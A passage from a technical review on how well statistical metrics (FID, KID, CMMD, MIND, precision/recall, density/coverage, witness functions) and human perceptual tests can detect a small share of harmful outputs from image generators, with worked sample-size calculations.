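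If a person or classifier checks all N outputs and finds none harmful, the harmful share ε may still be above zero. The probability of finding none is about e^(−Nε). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives Nε = 3.00, so with 95% confidence the share is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Outputs checked | Chance of finding none if ε is 1 in 100,000 | 95% limit on ε if none found | Harmful outputs per billion at that limit |
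|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 6 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Finding no harmful outputs in a sample of 50,000, the usual size for FID, is therefore compatible with a rate of 60,000 in a billion. It is also compatible with a rate of zero, since the limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The rule assumes that outputs are independent, that the prompts are typical of later use, and that the check catches every harmful output. If the check catches only four in five, the limit after 50,000 outputs rises from 6 to 7.5 in 100,000.

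### When about 1/ε outputs are enough

By the same formula, a sample of 3/ε outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one that is harmful. This is enough to detect the harm if each harmful output is recognisable on its own.

The example with |δ| = 10 and σ = 1 meets this condition if the features are normally distributed. Suppose the feature has mean 0 among ordinary images and the harmful share is 0.01%, so that a sample of 50,000 contains about five harmful images. The next table compares three statistics computed from this one feature. The last column divides the change in each statistic by the amount it normally varies by chance.

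| Statistic | Expected without harm | Expected with harm | Change relative to chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 1 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Number of images above 5 | 0.014 | 5.01 | 42 |

The five images are hard to detect from the mean and variance, which FID uses, but a simple count of extreme values reveals them almost every time. The information is present in the features and is lost when they are averaged. A tester who didn't know which of the 2,048 features to check could raise the threshold to 6, which would keep false alarms rare across all of them while still catching the harmful images almost always. Real features have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so in practice the threshold would have to be higher.

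Cai and Wu note that most tests based on moments have no power against such rare groups. A better choice is a statistic called higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin proposed for this problem. It applies the same idea as the count in the table to every possible threshold:

1. Count the outputs beyond the threshold.
2. Subtract the number expected if all outputs were ordinary.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of that number.
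4. Take the largest result over all thresholds.

The tester needs to know how ordinary outputs are distributed, but not the share of rare outputs or how far they lie from the rest.

### When about 1/ε² outputs are needed

Detection takes more outputs when harmful and ordinary ones overlap, so that no single output is conclusive. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies this case for language models, where the question is whether a model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training, which might make it behave slightly differently on them. If it saw a share ε of the questions, its responses follow the same kind of mixture as M.

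Let r(y) be the probability of an output y under Q divided by its probability under P. The quantity ρ measures how little P and Q overlap, where ρ² is the average of (r(y) − 1)² over ordinary outputs. It is zero if P and Q are identical and infinite if some harmful outputs could never occur as ordinary ones. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means s apart, ρ² = e^(s²) − 1, so ρ is 1 when s is about 0.83.

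1. An output y is 1 + ε(r(y) − 1) times as probable under M as under P.
2. Over ordinary outputs, r(y) − 1 averages zero and its square averages ρ², so the square of the ratio in step 1 averages 1 + ε²ρ².
3. For N independent outputs, the ratios multiply, and the average square becomes (1 + ε²ρ²)^N.
4. By a standard inequality, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 1 − ½√((1 + ε²ρ²)^N − 1) for any test.

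When the harmful share ε is small, the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities stays close to 1 unless Nε²ρ² is large enough, so the number of outputs N must grow in proportion to 1/ε². With ρ = 1, a harmful share of 1 in 1,000 and 50,000 outputs, that sum is at least 0.89 for every possible test. To detect the harm 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test needs about 6.2/(ε²ρ²) outputs, which is 6.2 million for the same share and ρ. If each harmful output were recognisable, checking 3,000 outputs would give a 95% chance of finding one.

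This formula is an approximation that fails when ρ is large. For two normal distributions whose means are 3 standard deviations apart, it gives a sample size of about 760 when the harmful share is 1 in 1,000. A sample of that size would contain no harmful output almost half the time, so 80% detection is impossible. Shihab and colleagues also found a practical version of the formula too optimistic in their experiments. In all nine settings that passed their validity checks, the recommended number of benchmark items gave a detection rate between 1% and 74%, below the 80% target. They got better results when they chose the sample size by simulating the actual test on known examples.

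Between heavy overlap and clear separation, the smallest detectable share changes gradually. Cai and Wu give the limit for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. They write the share as N^(−β) and the distance between the means as √(2r log N). For very large samples, reliable detection is possible when β is below

- ½ + r, if r is at most ¼;
- 1 − (1 − √r)², if r is between ¼ and 1;
- 1, if r is greater than 1.

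The formula gives the following values for 50,000 outputs. They are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theory is exact only as N approaches infinity.

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Smallest detectable share | Harmful outputs in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.26% | 130 |
| 2.3 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 3.3 | 0.005% | 2 or 3 |
| 4.7 | 0.002% | 1 |

### Features, detectors and false alarms

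These limits apply to whatever data the test uses. Feature extraction can lower ρ but never raise it. A person might recognise every harmful image at sight, so about 1/ε images would be enough. If the features of those images overlap with the features of ordinary ones, a test on the features would need about 1/ε² images. If the features are identical, ρ is zero and no number of images is enough.

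Reducing the features to a single number per image can lose more information. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, warns of this loss and extends the theory to data with many measurements per unit. One test he analyses does not require knowing the share of rare outputs, but it generally requires knowing both P and Q, which for a generator means knowing what the harmful outputs look like. Kotekal also distinguishes detecting a rare group from identifying its members, which can be impossible even when detection succeeds. A tester might then know that a generator produces harmful images without knowing which ones are harmful.

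False alarms can raise the number of samples needed to detect a harmful share ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of 1/ε². Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful images and 1% of harmless ones, which is about the rate at which the main classifier in *No Safe Dose* flagged outputs under safe prompts. The tester then has to show that the overall flag rate is slightly above 1%. For a yes-or-no classifier, the ρ of its flags is the difference between the two rates divided by the standard deviation of the flags on harmless images, which here is 0.89/0.0995, or about 8.9. The table compares this classifier with one that also catches 90% of harmful images but never raises a false alarm.

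| Harmful share | Outputs needed without false alarms | Outputs needed with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,300 | 77,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 7.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330,000 | 770 million |

The middle column is for a 95% chance of flagging at least one harmful image, and the last is for an 80% chance of detecting the raised rate, assuming the tester knows the false alarm rate exactly. In experiments by Shihab and colleagues, the testers had to estimate the normal rate from 250 clean examples, and they then could not detect some small shares however many other items they tested.

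Testers can avoid most of this extra sampling by having people review the flagged images. At a share of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 330,000 outputs would give reviewers about 3,300 images to check, of which about three would be harmful. The number of outputs needed is then again on the order of 1/ε. Some methods, covered later, can estimate rare probabilities from fewer samples.

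## Other distribution metrics, and tools that show where two sets differ

Researchers have proposed many replacements for FID because of its weaknesses. Some keep the Inception features and change only the distance, while others also change the features or score each image separately and then average the scores. Other tools return images or descriptions instead of a score, so a person can see where two sets differ.

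### KID and third-order averages

Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018). It is the squared MMD between two sets of Inception features, with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features. Multiplying out the kernel gives

KID = 3A₁ + 3A₂ + A₃.

A₁ is the squared difference between the two sets' means, averaged over all features. A₂ does the same with the mean product of each pair of features, and A₃ with the mean product of each group of three.

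The A₃ term lets KID detect some differences that FID misses. FID was zero in the earlier example where a harmful image at 7 made up a fifth of the output. The average cube in that example is 140 for the reference and 141.5 for the generator, so KID is 1.5², or 2.25. KID still misses the injured dogs in the first section's table, because the average cubes there are equal too.

With 2,048 features, A₃ is an average over about 8.6 billion combinations. If the difference of 1.5 affected only one feature, and that feature was independent of the others, KID would be 2.25 divided by 8.6 billion. This is about 1/360,000 of the 0.000095 that Chen measured between two sets of real images. Although KID can detect a third-order difference in principle, it can therefore miss one in any realistic sample.

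KID can also be worse than FID at detecting a loss of variety. Chen compared 1,000 points from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions with 1,000 others whose deviations from the mean were 5% smaller. FID detected the difference in 75% of repetitions and KID in 8%, when chance alone would give 5%.

### CMMD and the Gaussian kernel

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Rethinking FID* (2024), proposed CMMD, which replaces both the features and the kernel. It uses CLIP features and the Gaussian kernel

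k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 10,

and multiplies the squared MMD by 1,000. With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the researchers moved the four parts of a distribution further and further apart while keeping its overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the starting distribution stayed at zero, while the kernel distance rose to 244.9.

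They also ran the image generator Muse with all its refinement steps and with fewer, on the same 1,633 prompts. Three people compared each pair of images.

| Measure | Full version | Shortened version |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Only CMMD agreed with the raters. The comparison doesn't show whether the features or the kernel made the difference, since CMMD changes both.

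If harmful images have different features, an otherwise perfect generator can't get a true CMMD score of zero, but its score can still be too low to notice. Like KID, CMMD grows with the square of the harmful share ε. Gaussian similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed 2,000ε², which is 0.2 for a share of 1% and 0.002 for 0.1%. By comparison, the CMMD scores of the two versions of Muse differ by 0.23.

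The real effect may be much smaller if the CLIP features are first scaled to length 1, as is usual for comparing images with captions. No two features are then more than 2 units apart, so the kernel only varies between 0.98 and 1, and a harmful share of 1% gives a score of at most about 0.004. Over this narrow range, the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, so CMMD nearly equals ten times the squared distance between the two sets' mean features. Differences other than in the mean then contribute very little, even though CMMD is zero only for identical distributions.

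This limit is statistical, so a larger sample can overcome it. The chance variation in a squared kernel distance is inversely proportional to the number of images, so detecting a harmful share one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many images.

A narrower kernel helps when the harmful outputs closely resemble each other. Chen replaced up to half of a sample with slightly altered copies of its other members and restored the mean and covariance. With the smallest alterations, a test with a narrow Gaussian kernel ranked the samples almost perfectly by their share of copies (rank correlation 0.98), while FID, KID and a kernel of the usual width showed no useful relationship to that share. Five near-copies of one harmful picture among 50,000 outputs would barely change the mean, but they form ten near-identical pairs, which would stand out if the reference set had no duplicates.

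### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance also distinguishes any two different distributions, but estimating it in 2,048 dimensions takes far too many images. Estimating it is easy in one dimension, because sorting both sets of numbers and matching them in order gives the smallest total distance between pairs. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a metric.

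1. Choose a random direction in feature space and reduce each image to its position along that direction.
2. Sort the positions of the generated images and those of the real images.
3. Average the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 directions, average the results and multiply by three times the number of features, which brings the values close to those of FID.

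The researchers recommend using 5,000 images for MIND, a tenth of the usual number for FID. They also mixed CelebA faces into small ImageNet pictures at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%. With at least 5,000 images, MIND ordered the five levels correctly about as reliably as a Gaussian-kernel distance did, and more reliably than FID. This test resembles the problem of rare harmful outputs more closely than most tests of metrics do, but faces are an easy case because they look alike and differ from most ImageNet pictures. A metric could also order the five levels correctly without being able to distinguish 1% faces from none.

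Random directions can dilute a difference that lies in only one direction. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful images lie 10 units from the rest. In a typical random direction they are 10/√2,048, or about 0.22, units away, so they overlap almost completely with ordinary images. MIND then depends almost entirely on the shift in the mean and comes to about 300ε², where ε is the share of harmful images. At a share of 1%, MIND is 0.03. FID is higher, at 0.18, because it compares the full covariance, but it also varies more by chance.

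Berthet and colleagues also showed how to lower FID without visibly changing the pictures. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and calculated a target feature vector for each copy. The targets lie in pairs on opposite sides of the reference mean μ, at

μ ± √Tr(C) · u_i,

where C is the reference covariance and u_i is one of its principal directions. Each pair gets a weight proportional to the variance in its direction, so that the weighted mean and covariance equal those of the reference. Gradient descent then changed the pixels of each copy to bring its features closer to its target.

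| Metric | Score after the changes, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| FID | 11.2% |
| Gaussian-kernel distance | 12.2% |
| MIND | 31.1% |

The researchers had to magnify the differences between the original and altered pictures 100 times to make them visible. The set still consisted of one picture repeated 4,096 times, and the procedure does not depend on what that picture shows. A set of identical images starts with a very poor score, so 11.2% of that score may still be poor. But the Gaussian-kernel distance fell almost as much as FID, so a guarantee that only identical distributions score zero gives little protection against this kind of manipulation.

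### Precision, recall, density and coverage

The distances above combine realism and variety in one number. Sajjadi and colleagues separated the two in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018). A year later, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published the version in common use. This version draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach the image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Together, the balls represent the region where real images lie. It does the same for generated images.

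Naeem and colleagues added density and coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Both metrics use only the balls around real images, because a stray generated image can have a very large ball. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of the outputs are harmful and lie outside every ball around a real image.

| Metric | What it measures | Effect of the harmful 1% |
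|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated images inside at least one real ball | Falls by 1% of its value |
| Recall | Share of real images inside at least one generated ball | Can fall slightly or rise |
| Density | Average number of real balls around a generated image, divided by k | Falls by 1% of its value |
| Coverage | Share of real images with a generated image in their ball | Falls by about 0.0008 |

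Recall can rise because a harmful image far from all other generated images has a large ball, which may contain real images that no other generated image's ball contains.

The figure for coverage assumes k = 5, equal numbers of real and generated images, and an otherwise perfect generator. Each of a real image's nearest neighbors is then equally likely to be real or generated. A ball contains no generated image only if the five nearest images are all real, which has probability 1/2⁵, so the expected coverage is 0.969. If 1% of the outputs lie far from the real images, the probability rises to 1/1.99⁵ and coverage falls to 0.968. Even if half the outputs were harmful, coverage would still be 0.87.

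Precision falls in proportion to the harmful share ε rather than ε², but chance variation can still hide a small share. For a generator with a precision of 0.84 and 50,000 outputs, the standard deviation of the measured precision is about 0.0016. A harmful share of 1% lowers precision by 0.0084, which is easy to detect, but a share of 0.1% lowers it by only half a standard deviation.

The results for individual images are more useful than their average. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) proposes metrics of this kind for auditing a generator image by image. At a precision of 0.84, about 8,000 of 50,000 outputs lie outside every ball around a real image. If those 8,000 include all the harmful outputs, a reviewer can find them by checking about a sixth of the full set. This fails if the reference set contains a harmful image with few close neighbours, because such an image has a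 large ball and similar outputs inside it count as realistic.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, describe how good images can compensate for a bad one. For example, suppose k = 2, two generated images each lie in three of the balls around real images, and a third lies in none. Their scores are 3/2, 3/2 and 0, so density, which is the average, is 1. That value normally indicates a perfect result. Clipped Density limits each image's score to 1, which lowers the average to 2/3. It also limits the radius of each ball to the median radius.

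Clipped Coverage counts the generated images in the ball around each real image, again up to a limit, and then rescales the result. Salvy and colleagues designed both metrics so that a share x of bad outputs lowers a perfect score by x. A harmful share of 1% would lower it by 0.01, about 12 times its effect on ordinary coverage. But the best generators score only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10, so the small drop from a few harmful outputs would have to be detected alongside much larger drops from other faults.

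MAUVE (Pillutla et al., 2021) compares generated text with human-written text. It groups the features of passages from both sets into clusters and compares how often passages from each set fall into each cluster. A rare harmful passage changes these frequencies only slightly, and not at all if it replaces a harmless passage from the same cluster.

### Why robustness to outliers can hide harm

Salvy and colleagues want outliers to have little influence on a metric. This helps to detect harm when the outliers are reference images, because limiting the size of the balls around them stops distant outputs from counting as realistic. But it makes harm harder to detect when the outliers are outputs, because the harmful outputs may be the unusual ones.

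If a metric averages scores between 0 and 1 over n outputs, one output can change the result by at most 1/n. FID has no such limit. Among 50,000 outputs, a single feature vector 1,000 units from the mean would add about 20 to the variance in its direction. Harmful images are unlikely to have such extreme features, but FID's sensitivity to outliers, which makes it unreliable for ranking generators, can help detect a few very unusual outputs.

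Tests of metrics can count insensitivity to a single bad output as a success. In one test, Salvy and colleagues compared two sets of 25,000 points, with one outlier among the reference points and one bad point among the generated ones. They shifted the generated set in each direction and expected a good metric's score to fall equally fast either way, as it would without the two stray points. If the bad point is the harmful output, a metric that passes this test would miss it. The test is still reasonable for metrics of overall quality, since one corrupted file should not change the ranking of generators. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, make a similar objection to density and coverage, because unusual images matter when measuring diversity.

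### Tests that compare the metrics

Chen tested twelve existing metrics on eight kinds of change to the features of real CIFAR-10 images, including shifts in the mean, changes in spread and new dependence between features. Each repetition compared 200 unchanged images with 200 changed ones. Every metric had at least one kind of change that it detected in no more than 8% of repetitions, when false alarms alone would produce a rate of 5%.

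FID did best on linear dependence between features, detecting it 87% of the time, and KID did best on a shift in the mean, at 89%. Density did best, at 93%, when Chen added noise in directions in which real images hardly vary. A rare harmful output might also lie in such a direction, but Chen changed the whole sample rather than a small share of it. Chen's own metric, ZID, which combines several tests, detected every kind of change at least 70% of the time. All these rates depend on the strength of each change, which Chen chose in pilot runs.

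Chen's dropped-class test, mentioned earlier, also covered other metrics and other changes. The table gives the percentage of 300 repetitions in which each metric detected the change.

| Metric | CIFAR-10: less variety | CIFAR-10: added noise | CIFAR-10: shifted mean | CIFAR-10: 2 of 10 classes dropped | Tiny-ImageNet: 100 of 200 classes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 8 | 7 | 67 | 93 | 94 |
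| KID | 6 | 7 | 97 | 88 | 82 |
| MIND | 18 | 5 | 93 | 83 | 65 |
| Density | 96 | 86 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Recall | 68 | 26 | 5 | 10 | 28 |
| Coverage | 18 | 39 | 10 | 86 | 33 |
| ZID | 97 | 68 | 91 | 85 | 80 |

FID detected dropped classes best in both collections, ahead of recall and coverage, two metrics designed to measure missing content. Replacing FID with either could make a test less sensitive to such gaps. Density was best at detecting added noise but almost never detected the removal of half the classes.

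Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six fidelity metrics (which measure realism) and six diversity metrics on simple artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. The metrics included precision, recall, density and coverage, but not FID or KID. The best fidelity metric passed nine of the 14 checks on whether a metric measured what it should, and the best diversity metric passed seven. They concluded that all current metrics of these kinds are flawed and that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

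All twelve metrics failed one check that is especially relevant to harmful details, in which the two distributions differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others. Räisä and colleagues suggest that the other dimensions mask the difference because most of these metrics use ordinary distances between points. With 2,048 independent features of standard deviation 1, the squared distance between two images averages 4,096 and typically varies by about 128. A difference of 10 in one feature adds only 100, even though that feature alone would make the image easy to recognise.

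Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that artificial distributions are too simple by arguing that a metric that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complex ones. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful if people know its faults. Their conclusion predates the clipped metrics, which Salvy and colleagues report did well on the same checks. Räisä and colleagues also advise against using precision and recall when robustness to outliers matters. That advice may not suit a search for rare harm, where sensitivity to outliers can help.

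### How much of the training data generators cover

Dombrowski and colleagues measured diversity by counting how many training images a generator can "retrieve". Their Image Retrieval Score has four steps.

1. For each generated image, find the training image with the most similar features. The features usually come from SwAV, a network trained without labels.
2. Count how many different training images come up.
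3. Estimate how many would come up with unlimited outputs, assuming that each training image within the generator's reach is equally likely.
4. Divide the result by the score of a separate set of real images, which also fail to retrieve everything.

In a collection of 7,465 heart ultrasound videos, 1,277 real test frames retrieved 1,159 different videos. The small number of repeats implies that real frames could eventually retrieve about 86% of the collection. Frames from a generator retrieved only 692 different videos, and the estimated share they could eventually retrieve was 12.3%, which is 14.3% of the estimate for real frames.

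On ImageNet, no generator scored above 77%. The next table shows three of them.

| Generator | FID | Coverage | Image Retrieval Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-2-XS | 3.79 | 0.95 | 46% |
| EDM-2-XL | 2.92 | 0.97 | 77% |
| EDM-2-XXL | 2.87 | 0.97 | 75% |

Coverage was nearly the same for the smallest generator and the largest. When the researchers removed classes from a set of real ImageNet pictures, the retrieval score fell roughly in line with the number of classes left, but coverage stayed too high when there were few.

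The 77% depends on the feature extractor and on the assumption of equal probabilities, and the generators date from 2024 or earlier. The score can also exceed 100%, so it isn't a strict percentage; one face generator scored 151%. But other measures support the same conclusion. *The Vendi Score* (2022), which measures diversity from the similarities within one set, reports that no generator tested matched the diversity of its training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares real and generated images with the same class labels or captions. The real images were more diverse than those from all eight generators at every sample size.

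These scores help detect mode dropping but not added harmful content. Every generated image retrieves some training image, even one it has little in common with, so a harmful output can raise the retrieval score by retrieving an image that no other output did. The Vendi Score has no reference set and can count a new kind of harmful content as extra variety.

### Witness functions

A kernel distance can also show where two sets differ. Its witness function is an image's average similarity to the generated images minus its average similarity to the real ones. It is high where generated images are too common and low where they are too rare. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) applied the function to handwritten digits and examined those where it was highest and lowest.

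The squared MMD equals the average of f over the generated images minus its average over the real ones, so a high peak in f at only a few images changes it little. Suppose harmful images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while all other pairs have an average similarity of 0.1. If the harmful share ε is 0.1%, f is 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.0008 at a harmful image and zero at an ordinary one. The squared MMD is then 0.001 × 0.0008 = 0.0000008. The peak's height is proportional to ε, but its position doesn't depend on ε.

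If the similarities between ordinary images have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each set has 50,000 images, f still varies by about 0.0006 by chance, so the peak of 0.0008 is hard to distinguish from noise. A narrower kernel reduces this variation by comparing x only with its closest neighbours.

Such a local search could find a group of 21 similar harmful images among 50,000 outputs, or 0.04% of them. Suppose a tester pools the outputs with 50,000 real images and looks for outputs whose 20 nearest neighbours are all generated. Each image in the group qualifies if its nearest neighbours are the other 20. If the two distributions are the same, each neighbour is generated about half the time, and the chance that all 20 are is about one in a million. The tester would then expect about 0.05 false alarms over all the outputs, so the group would be convincing evidence of a difference.

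With ten times as many real images, a neighbour is generated only one time in 11, so six generated neighbours are enough, and the smallest convincing group is seven images, or 0.014%. Collecting more reference images can therefore help even if the number of outputs stays the same. The calculation assumes that the harmful images are closer to each other than to any real image, which may not hold for varied content.

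### Clustering what one set has more of

*An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) presents a method for finding groups of images that are more common in a generator's output than in the reference set. The method uses kernel covariance matrices, which work like ordinary covariance matrices but describe images by their similarities to one another.

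1. Compute the kernel covariance of the generated images and subtract η times that of the reference images.
2. Find the positive eigenvalues of the result and their eigenvectors.
3. For each eigenvector, show the generated images that match it best.

If the images form tight, well-separated clusters, each eigenvalue is approximately one cluster's share of the generated set minus η times that cluster's share of the reference set. The following example has three clusters.

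| Cluster | Generated share | Reference share | Eigenvalue, η = 1 | Eigenvalue, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Cats | 39% | 50% | −0.11 | −0.61 |
| Weapons | 1% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With η = 1, the largest positive eigenvalue belongs to the dogs, which are only somewhat more common than in the reference set. With η = 2, only content more than twice as common as in the reference set has a positive eigenvalue, so only the weapons remain. A larger η is therefore better for finding rare harm.

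This also reduces false alarms. If a harmless cluster makes up 1% of both distributions, its shares in two samples of 50,000 typically differ by about 0.06 percentage points, or 32 images. With η = 1, such chance differences would hide a harmful cluster of five images. With η = 2, the harmless cluster has an expected eigenvalue of −0.01 and is very unlikely to appear. Small harmless clusters could still appear, and varied harmful images may not form one cluster.

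Computing all the similarities takes a lot of computation for large sets. *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali, Li and Farnia, 2024) presents a faster version that approximates the kernel with random waves. Both methods show which group of images is new, while Lee and Kim's division of FID by direction shows only how the sets differ on average.

### Descriptions in words

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents VisDiff, which returns text descriptions instead of images. One network captions a random selection of images from each set, and a language model proposes differences from the captions, such as "people practising yoga". CLIP then measures how well each proposal fits every image in both sets, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. The researchers tested VisDiff on 187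 pairs of image sets with known differences, and also used it to compare ImageNet with a newer version and to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion.

In these test pairs, the known difference applied to whole sets, which made it much easier to find than a rare output. If the language model receives 60 captions from a set in which one image in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 94% chance that none of the captions describes a harmful image. The captions would then give the model no basis for proposing harmful content as a difference.

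The ranking step has a similar problem. A natural score for a proposal is the probability that it fits a random generated image better than a random real one, which is ½ if the two sets are the same. If a correct description of the harm fits every harmful image better than any real one but doesn't separate the other generated images from real ones, its score is ½ + ε/2, where ε is the harmful share of generated images. When ε is 1%, the score is 0.505, so a small but widespread difference in colour or lighting would rank higher.

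A tester could avoid both problems by first isolating a suspicious group with clustering or a witness function, then asking for a description of that group alone. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap et al., 2024) adapts the approach to text, using language models to propose and check differences in style between other models' answers. These differences are also usually common, so this version has the same difficulty with rare outputs.

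## What human perceptual tests can and cannot detect

Researchers often test a metric by how well it agrees with people, so a tester might ask people directly instead. People notice many things that image features don't encode, but what they detect in an experiment depends on which images they see, for how long, and what the tester asks. Most experiments use one of four designs.

| Design | What each person sees | Question | Correct by guessing |
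|---|---|---|---|
| Real or generated | One image | Is this image real? | 1 in 2, if half the images are real |
| Choice between two | An original and an altered or generated image | Which is the original? | 1 in 2 |
| Odd one out | Three images, two of them identical | Which one differs? | 1 in 3 |
| Preference vote | Two generated images | Which one is better? | There is no correct answer |

In the first three designs, researchers call images indistinguishable if people do no better than guessing. Vision scientists have done the most detailed work on how much this result depends on the experiment.

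### Synthesised scenes in peripheral vision

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the Ventral Stream*, tested the idea that the rest of a scene reaches the observer as local texture statistics. They divided a photograph into overlapping regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. The ratio of a region's diameter to that distance is the scaling, s. In each region they averaged products of filter responses, much as in the texture model of Portilla and Simoncelli, and then adjusted random noise until it had the same averages. The resulting images match the photograph near the centre but are scrambled further out, where in one image a woman's face blends into the spray of a fountain.

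Four observers looked at two synthesised versions of the same photograph for 200 milliseconds each. A third image followed, identical to one of the two, and the observers had to choose which one it matched. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. The researchers summarised the results with the formula

d′(s) = α(1 − s_c²/s²) if s > s_c, and 0 otherwise,

where d′ measures how well observers can tell the images apart and α is its maximum. The critical scaling s_c is the largest scaling at which they can only guess. At twice the critical scaling, d′ reaches three quarters of its maximum.

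The average critical scaling was 0.48, so the regions were about half as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze. This is close to the 0.46 that the researchers calculated for neurons in V2, an area of the visual cortex, from measurements in monkeys. Doubling the viewing time to 400 milliseconds generally made observers more accurate at large scalings but did not reliably change the critical scaling.

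In this experiment, "indistinguishable" means that observers looking at the centre could not tell two synthesised black and white images apart at a glance. They never compared either image with the photograph. This matters because two samples of random noise with the brightness and contrast of a photograph are hard to tell apart, but anyone can tell them from the photograph (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019, *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*).

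### Comparing synthesised images with the original

Wallis and colleagues tested both comparisons with the same texture model. Eight observers, including two of the paper's authors, saw three images for 200 milliseconds each and picked the odd one out. An eye tracker ended any trial in which an observer looked away from the centre. Ten of the 20 photographs were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with grass, leaves, gravel or fur. The table gives the critical scaling with its 95% interval.

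| Comparison | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two synthesised images | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| Original and synthesised image | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.43) |

At a scaling of 0.5, all the observers could tell the originals from the synthesised images. For scene-like photographs, they could still do so at 0.25, the smallest scaling the researchers managed to produce, where each image took about 35 hours to compute. The figure of 0.22 is therefore an extrapolation, and the true value may be lower.

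If the visual system averaged over the same regions for every picture, any image synthesised with those regions would have to look the same as the photograph it was made from. The photograph with the smallest critical scaling would therefore limit how large the regions could be. Wallis and colleagues conclude that the regions would have to be at least as small as those of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and that averaging at the scale of V2 does not explain how scenes look.

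The researchers had sorted the photographs partly by how difficult they were in a pilot experiment, which could have exaggerated the effect of content. They therefore ran another experiment with 389 photographs not chosen this way. They replaced a round patch of each photograph, centred about 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, with a synthesised texture. Four observers saw the original and altered versions one after the other and tried to pick the altered one. When the patch covered a texture, they did little better than guessing, even when its radius was almost 5 degrees. When it covered scene-like content, they readily detected the change at the three largest of the four patch sizes.

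*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) used simpler statistics, matching only local brightness and the strength of detail at each size and orientation. The choice of comparison made an even larger difference in this more recent study. The critical scaling was 0.065 when observers compared an original with a synthesised image, and 0.252 when they compared two images synthesised from noise. With very large regions, the synthesised images looked like clouds and nothing like the photograph, yet observers still found it hard to tell one synthesised image from another.

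Starting the synthesis from other photographs instead of noise lowered the second figure to 0.114, although only one observer, an author of the paper, took that test. Images made from noise are evidently a narrow sample of the images with the right statistics, and pairs from outside that sample can be easier to tell apart.

Broderick and colleagues did not confirm that the critical scaling depends on the photograph. In their experiment, content mainly affected observers' accuracy above the critical scaling. For a llama photograph with large cloud-like areas, accuracy never rose above 60%. The two studies used different statistics, so both findings may be correct.

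These results matter for testing generators because comparing two generators' outputs means comparing two synthesised images. People may find the outputs equally good even though both differ from photographs in the same way. A short viewing time can also hide faults. Some images that observers could not tell from the original at a glance had distortions that were obvious when the observers looked straight at them.

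### HYPE: is this image real?

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, adapted methods from vision science to score GANs. They showed paid raters one image at a time, half from the generator and half from its training data, and asked whether each was real. In the timed version, each image appeared only once, and the first in a series stayed up for 500 milliseconds. The exposure then got shorter after correct answers and longer after mistakes, until it settled near the shortest time the rater needed.

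The cheaper version has no time limit. Each of 30 raters judges 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the percentage of wrong answers. To qualify, raters must correctly classify at least 65% of real images and at least 65% of generated ones. The next table gives the results for celebrity faces at 64 by 64 pixels.

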